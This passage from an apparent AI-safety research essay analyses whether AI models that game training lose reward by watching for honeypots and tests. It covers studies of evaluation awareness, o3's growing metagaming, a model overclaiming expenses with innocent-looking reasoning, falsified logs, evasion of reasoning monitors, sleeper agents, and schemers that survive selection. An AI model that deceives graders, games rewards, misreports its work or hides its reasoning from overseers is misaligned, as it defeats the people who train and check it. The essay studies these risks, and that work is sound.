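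The likely reason is that RogueQwen's creators had also trained it to flatter with its reasoning switched off. It could therefore flatter without using its written reasoning, and training on that reasoning couldn't change this. The type-hint model depended more on what it wrote.

A penalty on tokens would probably have a similarly mixed effect. If a gamer needs written reasoning to recognise honeypots, the penalty makes it either less vigilant or less rewarded. If it can recognise them without written reasoning, the penalty may only stop it from writing about them, and it could stay vigilant without losing reward. Training with honeypots would also add a pressure that was absent here, since neither model lost reward when it failed to recognise a test. A gamer that stopped thinking about honeypots and then started taking them would lose reward, which might strengthen any ability it had to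 recognise them without written reasoning.

### When stated awareness changes little

Some models mention a test and then answer much as they would have anyway. In 2026, researchers studied eight open-weight reasoning models on four sets of 500 questions, which covered harmful requests, conflicts between a model's goals and its instructions, moral dilemmas, and politics. They inserted a sentence about being in a test into some samples of the models' reasoning and removed such sentences from others.

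A sentence inserted about a third of the way through had almost no effect on the answers. Removing the models' own remarks had small effects. The proportions of different answers differed by at most 3.7 percentage points between responses that naturally mentioned a test and those that did not.

The timing of the sentence made some difference. When it came at the very start of the reasoning, it moved political answers 11.3 points towards expressing no opinion. This suggests that the models had often settled on an answer before they mentioned a test. The effects also varied between models. GPT-OSS-120b moved towards left-leaning political answers while others became noncommittal, and Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect on harmful requests.

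If the remarks come after the decision, a model could drop them without changing its behaviour, and a length penalty would encourage it to. Their length in tokens would then be a poor measure of what vigilance requires. It's also possible that these models noticed tests but weren't inclined to act differently in them. Phan and colleagues saw something similar in agents that cheated as often when they suspected a test of honesty as when they didn't. Such a model uses tokens on suspicion without gaining any reward from it, so it gets less reward than either a cooperative model or a competent gamer.

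The effect could still be strong in a gamer despite this result. The models rarely gave harmful or misaligned answers, so there was little misconduct for test awareness to prevent. The result also conflicts with the finding in *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* that statements reinforce test behaviour, but that finding comes from a model trained to behave differently in tests. A gamer would presumably be more like that model, because honeypot penalties would teach it to hold back when it suspects a test.

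### The comparison that nobody has made

None of these experiments shows how much reward a gamer loses by watching for tests, because none compares its training reward with that of an otherwise identical cooperative model. The section sign and the type hints earn no reward. The models that produce them don't have to decide whether a chance to cheat is real, and they lose nothing if they are wrong.

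Matching the two models is difficult. Donnelly and colleagues' model scored 88.4% on MMLU when its instructions didn't mention testing, and the original Qwen model scored 91.5%. But the trained model still scored only 88.5% when its instructions said that it was not in an evaluation and it almost never added the sign. The loss therefore came from the training that created the model, not from recognising tests. Attributing the loss to watching for tests would give a figure of about 0.03 points per question, thirty times the value in the worked example.

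To measure the loss directly, researchers would give two copies of one model equal practice at the task. They would train one copy to take real opportunities when it was confident enough, and the other never to take them. They would then run both on ordinary tasks with no opportunities or honeypots. The difference in reward would be the gamer's loss from routine screening and needless caution. Adding honeypots that both models decline would show the further loss from careful checks.

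Such an experiment would need to be very large if it relied on scores alone. With about 14,000 MMLU questions in each condition, chance alone would typically produce a difference about as big as the 0.4-point gap in Donnelly and colleagues' accuracy figures. A test of that size could miss a real loss of 0.004 points per question, four times the loss from vigilance in the worked example. If the two models' results were independent, it would take about 800,000 questions per model to distinguish a loss of 0.001 clearly from chance. Giving both models the same questions would reduce that number, because much of the variation comes from differences in question difficulty.

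## Whether reinforcement learning removes or strengthens the habit

Even without such a measurement, researchers can see how vigilance changes during training. If thinking about tests and graders only wastes computation, reinforcement learning should gradually reduce it. In a study published in March 2026, OpenAI found that such reasoning became more common while the company was training its model o3.

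### Reasoning about graders in o3

The study covers a stage of o3's training in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the model more capable, before any safety or alignment training. The researchers took versions of the model from different points in this stage and gave them alignment tests, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Early on, 2% of samples included a statement by the model that it was in an alignment test. By the end, 20.6% did, although OpenAI had not trained the model on alignment tests.

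On hard engineering tasks, the model never wrote that it was in an alignment test, either early or late in the stage, so it hadn't simply learned to repeat that phrase everywhere. But metagaming, the broader habit of reasoning about grading or oversight, rose on both the engineering tasks and the alignment tests.

Some of this reasoning looks very much like vigilance. In one scenario, the instructions prohibited using code for calculations. The model first reasoned that nobody could tell, then noted that running code would leave a record, and decided to obey. In another, which set an impossible coding task, it considered whether hidden tests would run after submission and catch its workaround. It also began to search its surroundings for a grader it assumed was there, and to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was judging it.

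One scenario pressures the model to falsify a log after it has recorded values over a required limit. The share of samples with metagaming rose steadily in that scenario while the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. A length penalty would therefore not have penalized the increase, though thoughts about graders may still have displaced thoughts about the task.

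The model also didn't get significantly better over the stage at recognising tests when researchers showed it records of past interactions and asked which came from tests. OpenAI suggests that training changed how readily the model reasoned about tests rather than how well it could spot them. In the earlier worked example's terms, d′ may have stayed about the same while the model wrote more about whether it was being tested.

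The model was also selective about when it did this. In a question-answering scenario, the researchers told it that it was being evaluated and that either a high score or a low score, depending on the version, would block its deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the high-score version, where the model had a reason to underperform. A habit this selective saves computation, as the quick screen does in the earlier example.

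In many of the alignment scenarios, the model's rate of misconduct rose or stayed high, even though it thought so much about overseers. This is less surprising because this stage had no alignment scenarios in which misconduct could have lost it reward. A gamer trained with honeypots would have had more reason to act on its suspicions.

### After alignment training

OpenAI then compared the model at the end of this stage with the released version of o3, which had also gone through alignment training. On the impossible coding task, metagaming fell slightly, from 62.1% of samples to 58.3%. In the question-answering scenario, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

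In the log scenario, by contrast, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. This may be a success, with the model having learned to keep honest logs because it should. But it may instead have learned that scenarios like this one reward honesty, and stopped writing that thought down. Either change would lower both rates, and OpenAI was still working on a way to tell them apart.

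The less comforting explanation is worth taking seriously because, before alignment training, the model had speculated in its reasoning that the log scenario might score how believable its answer was. A model that believes this can do well in alignment training by changing one detail and expecting to be scored on honesty instead. OpenAI points out that this may be easier than learning to act on the intended principles.

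An experiment with expense claims shows how a model's reasoning can change while its apparent purpose stays the same. A researcher rewarded a model for getting more money back and penalised it for openly planning to lie about what it had spent. The model ended up consistently claiming too much, with reasoning that looked innocent, and it still did so when the researcher deleted the reasoning. The comparison with o3 isn't exact, because o3's conduct in the log scenario did improve. The reason for o3's conduct might have stayed the same, but that is harder to see than an inflated claim.

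Further capability training may bring the habit back. OpenAI also saw more reasoning about the reward process when it gave safety-trained models extra capability training, though it didn't study this in depth.

The habit is rare in everyday use, at least in what models write. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with its coding agent Codex, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in another sample. If each of those Codex conversations spent 2,000 tokens on metagaming, the average over the whole sample would be 0.2 tokens per conversation, which would reduce reward by 0.000002 points under the length penalty used earlier. Training tasks probably provoke more metagaming than ordinary use does, so this figure only illustrates how little an occasional habit can reduce reward.

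### How the skill could pay for itself

OpenAI suggests that metagaming helps models earn reward in many environments, so reinforcement learning on capable models may keep producing it. In programming tasks, for example, a model often gets a description of the program and perhaps a few sample tests, while a hidden set of tests decides the score. A model that reasons about what those tests are likely to check earns more reward without cheating, because it will handle inputs it might otherwise miss, such as empty files and very large numbers.

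A model that is used to predicting what will check its work, and how, is also likely to detect a honeypot, where the checker seems oddly easy to fool. Vigilance for hidden tests would then be a by-product of a skill that training rewards for other reasons.

One finding in the study fits this account. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare across o3's training environments during the stage when metagaming grew, so metagaming probably didn't raise reward through cheating. It may have raised reward by improving honest work, or by helping the model suit a grader's preferences in ways that wouldn't count as a hack. It may also not have raised reward at all.

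The by-product account changes what counts toward the vigilance cost, c. In the worked example, the gamer with a d′ of 1 gains 0.00035 points per episode from gaming and loses 0.001 to vigilance. Suppose 0.0009 of this loss comes from working out what the grader rewards and only 0.0001 from judging whether an opportunity is a trap. The reward gap between the gamer and the cooperative model then depends on whether the cooperative model also works out what the grader rewards, and on whether doing so increases reward.

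| Who works out what the grader wants | Effect on honest work | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only the gamer | None | −0.00065 |
| Both models | The same for both | 0.00025 |
| Only the gamer | Adds 0.002 points | 0.00135 |

In the middle row, the larger part of the lost reward cancels out, and the gamer moves from behind the cooperative model to ahead of it. In the last row, the gamer would lead even if training contained no real opportunities, because it would be better at the ordinary task.

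In this last case, the gain from reading the grader should include only reward that honest work could also have earned, such as the points for handling an empty file. If a model notices that graders like long answers and pads its own, the extra reward comes from a grading error and already counts as a real opportunity in the formula.

### Whether a cooperative model would learn it too

A cooperative model writing a program also considers empty files, because users will want the program to handle them. It may identify the same requirements without ever considering hidden tests. Where the reward matches what the developers intended, trying to score well and trying to help the user take much the same reasoning. I see no reason to expect the gamer to be much better at that reasoning or to spend much more effort on it.

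A gamer and a cooperative model can use some of the same knowledge, but only the gamer can use knowledge of the grader's mistakes, such as knowing that nobody will open a certain file. Looking for these blind spots and judging whether developers planted them is therefore extra work for the gamer.

Both models could still recognise tests. Researchers have trained models that notice tests and behave much the same anyway. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, calls a model evaluation-cooperative if it helps evaluators form accurate beliefs about how it behaves in real use. This is narrower than being cooperative in general, because an evaluation-cooperative model might cheat in real use and would then cheat in the test too.

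The researchers trained models on generated documents that describe them as cooperating with evaluators. In five of seven settings, this closed 70–100% of the gap between the models' behaviour in tests and in real use. In one of those five, the type-hint version of Llama Nemotron had differed in its use of type hints by 51.5 percentage points between answers that mentioned a test and answers that didn't. Training on the cooperation documents cut the difference to 6.3 points, while training on unrelated documents left it at 40.2. In the other two settings, the cooperation documents worked no better than unrelated ones.

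The model could still recognise a test, since the type-hint comparison includes answers in which it said it was in one, but it had mostly stopped acting on that recognition. A cooperative model could also keep the ability, and both models would then lose the same amount of reward to it, so neither would gain an advantage.

The computation the two models use to recognise tests might not always cancel out, though, because they could start with the same amount and end up with different amounts. If recognising tests takes computation and a cooperative model never uses the result, long training could gradually remove the habit. A gamer that lost it would start taking the bait in honeypots, and the penalties would train it to recognise tests again. The experiments can't settle this, because the researchers instilled the trait with documents and didn't follow it through a long run of reinforcement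 learning. One sceptic expects such a run to override the trait if the trait conflicts with a model's other goals.

Good scores don't show which models are following the grader. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests for this by using generated documents to change what a model believes the grader rewards. If the model's behavior changes with the belief, it was at least partly following the grader. A test like this could help explain the fall in the log scenario, where o3's written reasoning no longer reveals much.

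### Long arguments about a simple choice

The by-product account suggests that a capable model gives up little by being vigilant. The researchers who studied o3 found less favourable results in a toy environment. The model had to output a number, and a hint about the reward favoured odd numbers over what the instructions asked for. They compared versions from early and late in capability training with the released o3.

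The late version followed the hint more often than the other two, across different wordings and different names for the reward. Even when the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a very hard-to-read programming language, the model decoded it by reasoning alone and followed it. Telling the model that using the hint would be misaligned didn't stop it completely.

The model considered almost every plausible explanation of the environment's real purpose, often several times. If a gamer reasoned like this on every task, its vigilance cost would be large. But the toy environment contained little else to think about, so the length of these arguments isn't a good estimate of how much the model would reason this way while fixing a program.

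The arguments also led to little caution. When the researchers threatened audits, the late version became somewhat more careful, but it still sometimes used the hint when it was almost certain to be caught. When they then told it that people would review its reasoning every time it used the hint, it sometimes concluded that this was a bluff because the dataset was too big for anyone to check.

A gamer that reasoned its way into dismissing real threats would do badly in training with honeypots. o3 had little chance to learn otherwise, because its training up to that point had put little pressure on it to appear well behaved. Trusting hints about reward may have worked well enough. The released version followed the hint less often, but researchers don't know how much safety training removed the tendency and how much it only hid it.

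### Why a useless habit can survive

Reinforcement learning strengthens all the reasoning in high-scoring attempts, including sentences that didn't contribute to the score. Metagaming could therefore survive training without increasing reward.

In one example, researchers trained a model to approve or refuse loan applicants according to a secret rule, such as approving everyone who mentioned being Canadian. After training, the model still wrote out its reasoning before each decision, even though it had learned to apply the rule without reasoning first. When the researchers made it answer immediately, its answers were similar and only slightly less accurate.

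Reinforcement learning can even make useless reasoning more common if that reasoning tends to accompany something useful. Suppose a model works carefully on half of its attempts, earning 0.8 points on average, and carelessly on the rest, earning 0.6. It talks about graders in 30% of the careful attempts and 10% of the careless ones, and this talk lowers its reward by 0.01 points. Three quarters of the attempts with such talk are careful, so they still average 0.74 points, compared with about 0.69 for the others.

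Careful work scores slightly better without the talk than with it, so with enough attempts, training could favor removing the talk, provided that the network can work carefully without it. If the careful work and the talk depend on the same weights, strengthening one will tend to strengthen the other.

A length penalty would make it easier for training to remove useless sentences. Without one, those sentences may not reduce the model's reward at all, so the survival of a habit is mainly evidence that the habit didn't reduce reward much.

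The tenfold rise in o3's statements about alignment tests is stronger evidence that metagaming increases reward than the habit's mere survival would be. In other tests, at least some such statements affected how often the released o3 misbehaved. But a thought can change a model's behavior without increasing its reward. To find out whether metagaming increases reward, researchers would have to suppress it on the training tasks and see whether the scores fell.

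A related disagreement is about how flexible these habits are. A model might work out what each grader rewards case by case, or it might have learned reflexes that used to score well, such as making its work sound more successful than it was. Reflexes take little computation, but they are a poor defence against a new kind of honeypot. A gamer that relied on them would lose little reward to vigilance, but it would probably also have a low d′.

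### Newer models

The models of 2026 have continued the trend modestly. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports that metagaming rose slightly over training when averaged across all the data, but it varied a lot between datasets and fell significantly in some evaluations. At the same reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol metagamed slightly more than GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another slight rise in metagaming during training, with variation across datasets. If metagaming lost models much reward, we would expect it to decline. The slight rise could mean that metagaming increases reward a little, or that it has no effect on reward and happens to accompany good work.

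GPT-6 Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack a honeypot. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, in which a model must capture a hidden piece of text, and planted a copy that was easier to reach in a system the model wasn't supposed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol substantially attacked the planted system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the real problem 1.3% of the time.

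OpenAI hadn't built training honeypots that resembled this test, but its training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks. Astra may have generalised from those penalties to leaving systems like the honeypot alone. It may also have become warier. When Astra reasoned about grading, it mostly considered whether the problem was deliberately impossible, whereas Sol also considered how the honeypot was built. If Sol recognised the trap in runs where it attacked anyway, its vigilance didn't make it cautious.

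Astra did seem more alert to tests in general. When OpenAI replayed real coding tasks with simulated tools, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra also received 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct. The difference was about 57% when the researchers excluded every task where either model had shown this awareness, so stated awareness doesn't explain Astra's better conduct, though unstated awareness still might.

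Astra said it was in an evaluation much more often in scenarios run by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. OpenAI reports that it did so in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in these tests was not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

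These statements may also become a less reliable guide to the habit. With written reasoning switched off, Astra could do far more than earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. It therefore has less need to write down its suspicions.

So far, signs of evaluation awareness are still increasing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes from OpenAI's November system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra. The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests, but the newer one was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Mowshowitz expects future versions to be aware of every evaluation unless OpenAI changes course.

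This happened in a model that, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, does better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Awareness can evidently increase while output gets shorter, though the company measured awareness and output length on different tasks, and many other things changed between the two releases.

In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that the model seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is an impression from using the model, not a measurement. We would expect this behavior if training had rewarded the model for understanding its graders, and a model with that skill would already have much of the ability it needs to spot a honeypot.

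## How large a reward gap must be before training acts on it

A training gamer can earn less reward than a cooperative model and still survive training. Reinforcement learning works from a limited number of noisy attempts, so a small enough difference in average reward may never affect the result. The threshold depends on how much the scores vary, how long training lasts and how common each policy was at the start.

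### Slack and noise

Carlsmith raises slack, training's tolerance of small shortfalls in reward, as a problem for his own speed argument. He estimates that deciding to game takes about 0.1% of a network's computation, but this counts against schemers only if training optimises hard enough to respond to so small a difference, and he isn't sure it does. He thinks other factors could easily outweigh it, such as how much room the model has to write out its reasoning or how early developers stop training.

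Suppose rewards vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as they do when a model earns one point for each success and succeeds half the time. If we average n episodes for each of two policies, the difference between the averages has a standard error, or typical chance error, of 0.5 × √(2/n). A common threshold for ruling out chance is twice the standard error, which a gap of Δ reaches at n = 2/Δ² episodes per policy.

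In the worked example, the training gamer loses 0.001 in reward by watching for hidden tests. Detecting a gap that small takes 2 million episodes for each policy, compared with 20,000 for a gap of 0.01.

Part of the noise comes from differences in task difficulty, and many training algorithms reduce it by comparing several attempts at the same task. If scores then vary by only 0.1 points, 80,000 episodes for each policy are enough to detect a gap of 0.001.

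A length penalty can make small losses much easier to detect. Suppose that every attempt at a task is correct, lengths vary by about 1,000 tokens, and the penalty is 0.01 points per thousand tokens, as before. Rewards then vary by only 0.01 points. A policy that writes 100 more tokens than another loses 0.001 points, a difference that would take about 800 attempts with each policy to detect. Developers therefore have some control over slack, though a length penalty doesn't affect vigilance that takes no extra tokens.

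### How small pressures add up

Gradient descent adjusts the weights after every batch of attempts, even when it isn't yet clear which policy is better, so a small but consistent advantage can build up over a long training run. Luck also builds up, but more slowly, because good and bad luck partly cancel out.

If two policies are equally common and their rewards again have a standard deviation of 0.5, the reward gap Δ pushes the model towards the better policy by an amount proportional to N × Δ over N episodes. On the same scale, luck typically pushes it by √N in either direction. With a gap of 0.001, the push from the gap after 10,000 episodes is 10, compared with about 100 from luck. The two are equal after a million episodes, and after 4 million the push from the gap is twice as large.

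Four million episodes split between two policies is 2 million each, the same number as before. So training can act on a reward gap without a statistical test, but it needs about as many episodes as a test would before it reliably favours the better policy. With fewer episodes, it might favour either one.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, the toy model from March 2026, describes how a pattern of reasoning spreads through training. In the model, each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about how to get reward or doesn't. Three quantities determine whether the reasoning becomes more common:

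- The skill gap is the average reward of attempts with this reasoning minus the average reward of attempts without it.
- Learnability is how quickly each kind of attempt improves with practice.
- Transfer is how much a change learned in one training environment carries over to others. The habit of reasoning about reward can transfer, and so can skill at using it.

With a single environment, the reasoning can take over either by earning more reward from the start or by starting with equal reward and improving faster. Each kind of attempt improves in proportion to how often the model makes it, so a rare pattern improves slowly.

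Transfer matters more when training covers many environments. A habit of asking what the grader will check could help in almost all of them, while a trick for fixing one kind of bug helps only with that bug. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as task-specific skills, more diverse training makes it more likely to take over. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more environments it needs to take over, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log graph.

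This result supports Cotra's suspicion that variety in training could make gaming more likely, but the post's model doesn't directly compare gamers with cooperative models. It groups together all attempts made without reasoning about reward, which would include those of a cooperative model and those of a model that flatters graders out of habit. The result comes from assumptions and simulations, and the post proposes testing it with experiments on language models.

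The model also leaves out any penalty for reasoning. A footnote sets aside length penalties, and one reader asked for a penalty to be added. The reader argued that reasoning about reward may not be worthwhile if it only supplements task-specific skills that the AI needs anyway.

### How long a fixed gap takes to matter

In the simplest version of such a model, there is one environment and the gap between two policies stays fixed at Δ. If each policy's share grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average, then:

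odds after t units of training = starting odds × e^(Δt)

One unit of training is the amount in which a reward gap of one point would multiply the better policy's odds by e, or about 2.7. The number of episodes in a unit depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. If the gap is Δ points, the better policy goes from even odds to 99 to 1 after (ln 99)/|Δ| units, or about 4.6/|Δ|.

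| Reward gap | Episodes per policy to tell them apart | Units from even odds to 99 to 1 | Odds after 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 200 million | 46,000 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 2 million | 4,600 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 460 | 22,000 to 1 |

After 1,000 units of training, a gamer that earns 0.001 points less than a cooperative model still has a share of about 27%, while one that earns 0.01 points less has almost none.

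Given unlimited training, any reward gap is enough. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* for a model that mixes several fixed policies, where training changes only how often the model uses each one. The share of every policy that earns less than the best eventually falls to zero, however small the gap. The proof assumes that training follows the exact average reward, without random variation from which attempts the model happens to make.

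Barzdukas and colleagues also point out that the growth rule above, the replicator equation, requires natural gradient ascent, which adjusts each training step according to how much it changes the model's behaviour. Under ordinary gradient ascent, learning slows down as one policy becomes rare. Their equations then give about 54/|Δ| units to get from even odds to 99 to 1, or 54,000 units for a gap of 0.001. Reaching 90% takes about 6.6/|Δ| units, and going from 90% to 99% takes seven times as long. A losing policy could therefore keep a share of a few per cent for most of a training run.

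Their experiments on small language models confirm that training can select between whole policies. They taught a one-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answered science questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. They then trained the model with rewards for correct answers to questions labelled A, and it came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same kind of questions labelled B.

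But in this experiment, Bob earned nothing on the training questions while Alice was right about 60% of the time, so the gap was roughly 600 times the 0.001 in the worked example. The training run had at most 128,000 attempts. By the earlier calculation, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a run of that length could reliably act on a gap of about 0.006 but not on one of 0.001.

Reward gaps also change during training, and an early advantage can outweigh a small permanent loss for a long time. *Physics of RL* assumes that attempts with and without reasoning about reward can eventually reach the same perfect score. If they do, the skill gap closes, and the only remaining gap is any reward lost because of the reasoning.

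Suppose that reasoning about reward starts out in 1% of attempts with a lead of 0.05 points. The lead shrinks by a factor of e every 100 units as the other attempts improve, while the reasoning also loses 0.001 points throughout. Under the simple growth rule, its share rises to about 48% by unit 390. The loss then exceeds the lead, so the share slowly falls, returning to 1% at about unit 5,000. A developer who stopped training at unit 1,000 would find the reasoning in about 36% of attempts, even though it had been reducing reward on net for most of the run.

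### What decides a tie

When two policies earn the same reward, the outcome can depend on which was more common at the start. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that under ordinary gradient ascent, the more common of two equally good policies grows faster. The model tries it more often, so training reinforces it more often.

For example, suppose that a model fails in 90% of its attempts, succeeds by gaming in 6% and succeeds by cooperating in 4%, and that gaming and cooperating earn the same reward. When failures have fallen to 1%, the equations put gaming at about 91.5% and cooperating at about 7.5%. Under the replicator equation, the two would keep their original ratio of three to two and finish at about 59% and 40%. The effect of a small head start therefore depends on the training algorithm.

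One of the experiments contained a tie of this kind. The researchers trained a model on examples of three policies, which answered questions labelled with years up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. The 2024 policy supplied 80% of the examples, the 2025 policy 15% and the 2026 policy 5%. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025 then favoured the 2025 and 2026 policies equally, since both answered such questions. Afterwards, the model followed the 2025 policy, which had started out more common than the 2026 policy, 81% of the time. The 2026 policy became dominant only after further training on questions labelled 2026.

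Chance can also decide between equally rewarded actions. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, posted in July 2026 by the AI safety research group Geodesic, two such actions start out equally likely. Training on a sample of attempts can end up favouring either one, because whichever action the model happens to try more in the first few steps gets reinforced and becomes more likely. Smaller batches and a higher learning rate make the outcomes more varied.

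If one policy has a head start, training can take longer to switch to another that earns more reward. Geodesic modelled a choice between solving tasks honestly, which works 80% of the time, and a hack that always works. When the hack was rare at first, the model learned the honest solution before eventually switching to the hack. A cooperative policy with a strong enough head start might therefore survive a moderately long training run even where gaming earns more reward, but it would lose to gaming with more training.

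### Where the head start comes from

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (December 2025), offers a way to think about such starting advantages. Mallen and Shlegeris predict a model's motives from how strongly training reinforces each motive because of the behaviour it produces, and from how likely the motive was for other reasons, which they call implicit priors.

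They compare this to Bayesian inference, in which a person multiplies prior odds by the strength of the evidence. The growth rule has the same form. With a gap of 0.001 against the gamer, 1,000 units of training divide its odds by 2.7. If it started at 10 to 1, it would still be ahead at about 3.7 to 1, and it would draw level with the cooperative model after 2,300 units in total.

Several implicit priors could matter when a gamer and a cooperative model earn nearly the same reward:

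- Pretraining on human text makes some behaviour likely before reinforcement learning begins. Developers may add to this by describing the conduct they want, which makes cooperative motives especially familiar to the model.
- Simplicity may favour reward-seeking and scheming, because one general motive can produce high-scoring behaviour everywhere and may take fewer parameters than many specific ones.
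- The number of possible goals may favour scheming over reward-seeking, since a great many different long-term goals would all give a model a reason to scheme.
- Speed favours reward-seekers over schemers, and may favour a collection of specific habits over both.

These considerations support different conclusions, and nobody has measured them on a common scale. Speed doesn't clearly favour cooperation either, because the collection of habits it favours could include cheating on one kind of task and flattering graders on another, with no general concern for what the developers want. Carlsmith observes that if the differences in reward are too small to matter, our expectations should depend on what we thought likely beforehand.

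Mallen and Shlegeris add that more selection eventually overwhelms some priors, including the one from pretraining, but not others. One that can last is the tendency, mentioned earlier, for a schemer to gradually lose its unused reasoning and become a terminal gamer.

However, unused behaviour doesn't always disappear. Barzdukas and colleagues cite earlier experiments on "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The misbehaviour survived reinforcement learning on prompts without the trigger. Those models had learned the behaviour directly from examples, though, so a schemer's plans might be less durable.

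Developers also select models in ways that reward doesn't capture. They test a model before release and may change the training if they dislike what they find. Mallen and Shlegeris think this works against many misaligned motives. For example, an honest test that offered high reward for misconduct would expose a terminal gamer. A schemer is less likely to fail such a test, because it wants to reach deployment. When two policies earn nearly equal reward in training, these tests could decide between them, but they could also favour the schemer that hides best.

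### Why honeypot penalties are easier to learn from

How easily training can respond to a loss depends partly on how the loss is spread across episodes, which the average reward gap leaves out. Suppose one gamer loses 0.001 points to vigilance in every episode. Another loses nothing to vigilance but takes 5% of the honeypots in the worked example. Honeypots appear in 1% of episodes and taking one loses 2 points, so the second gamer's average loss is also 0.001 points (0.01 × 0.05 × 2).

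The second gamer loses reward in only one episode out of 2,000. In that episode it scores 2 points less than it would have with honest work, which is four times the usual standard deviation of 0.5. If training compares several attempts at the same task, the attempt that took the honeypot scores clearly below the others, and the update weakens whatever led to that action. The first gamer loses a little on every task, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in scores.

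Training is therefore likely to correct poor judgement about honeypots long before it removes a small vigilance cost. Mallen and Shlegeris think this is a particular danger for schemers. A capable AI may know a lot about how developers train and deploy models but still struggle to tell whether it is in training or deployment. A schemer that looks for chances to attack needs to get this right, unlike a model that follows fixed habits.

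Penalties could remove such a schemer or only teach it to avoid honeypots. In the second case, it becomes the cautious gamer in Cotra's argument, and the remaining reward gap is small and evenly spread, the kind that is hardest for training to act on.

Geodesic suggests in a footnote how penalties might shift a model's motives as well as its actions. A faithful motive and a scheming one might both contribute when a model does what its developers want. But the scheming motive sometimes leads to misconduct, so it supports the rewarded action less consistently. Training might then gradually strengthen the faithful motive, even if it was much weaker at first. A schemer that never misbehaved during training would avoid this effect.

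### Machines that drop unused threats

Game theory has a precedent for a very small penalty deciding a tie. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) studies players who choose simple machines to play for them. Each machine has a fixed number of states. A state specifies the machine's next move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next.

In each round of Rubinstein's game, both players earn 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other loses 1. The strategy tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It needs two states, one for cooperating and one for retaliating.

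When two tit-for-tat machines meet, both cooperate forever and neither uses its retaliating state. If players prefer machines with fewer states, but only when the average payoff is the same, each player will want to drop that state, since a machine that always cooperates earns just as much without it. But once one player has dropped it, the other can earn 3 per round instead of 2 by always defecting. Two tit-for-tat machines are therefore not an equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing machines alone.

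*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) extends the analysis to more general ways of weighing payoffs against complexity. It finds a "striking discontinuity" in the set of equilibria. Many outcomes that players can sustain when complexity is ignored become impossible once it counts against a strategy at all.

The gamer's ability to exploit a real opportunity resembles the retaliating state. If training contains no real opportunities, the ability never earns reward, and if keeping it lowered reward even slightly, training would favour a model without it. Rubinstein's machines can keep a threat if it relies on states that they also use in normal play. Similarly, a gamer could keep its ability if training sometimes rewarded cheating, or if the ability relied on skills that also helped with honest work, as reasoning about hidden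 tests might.

The comparison fails partly because Rubinstein's players choose the best machine exactly, so they respond to any saving, while gradient descent may take tens of thousands of units of training to respond to a gap of 0.001. Even among exact players, the result depends on what kinds of machine they can use. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) proved that the full range of equilibrium payoffs returns if players are penalized for using memory and can choose their machines at random.

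The costs also differ in kind. Rubinstein's model penalizes players for each state they store, however often they use it, and leaves out the effort of working out what to do. A gamer's ability to exploit opportunities uses no computation while dormant, so it adds nothing to the vigilance cost. The space that ability takes up in the network's weights is a closer match to Rubinstein's penalty, but ordinary reward doesn't penalize it.
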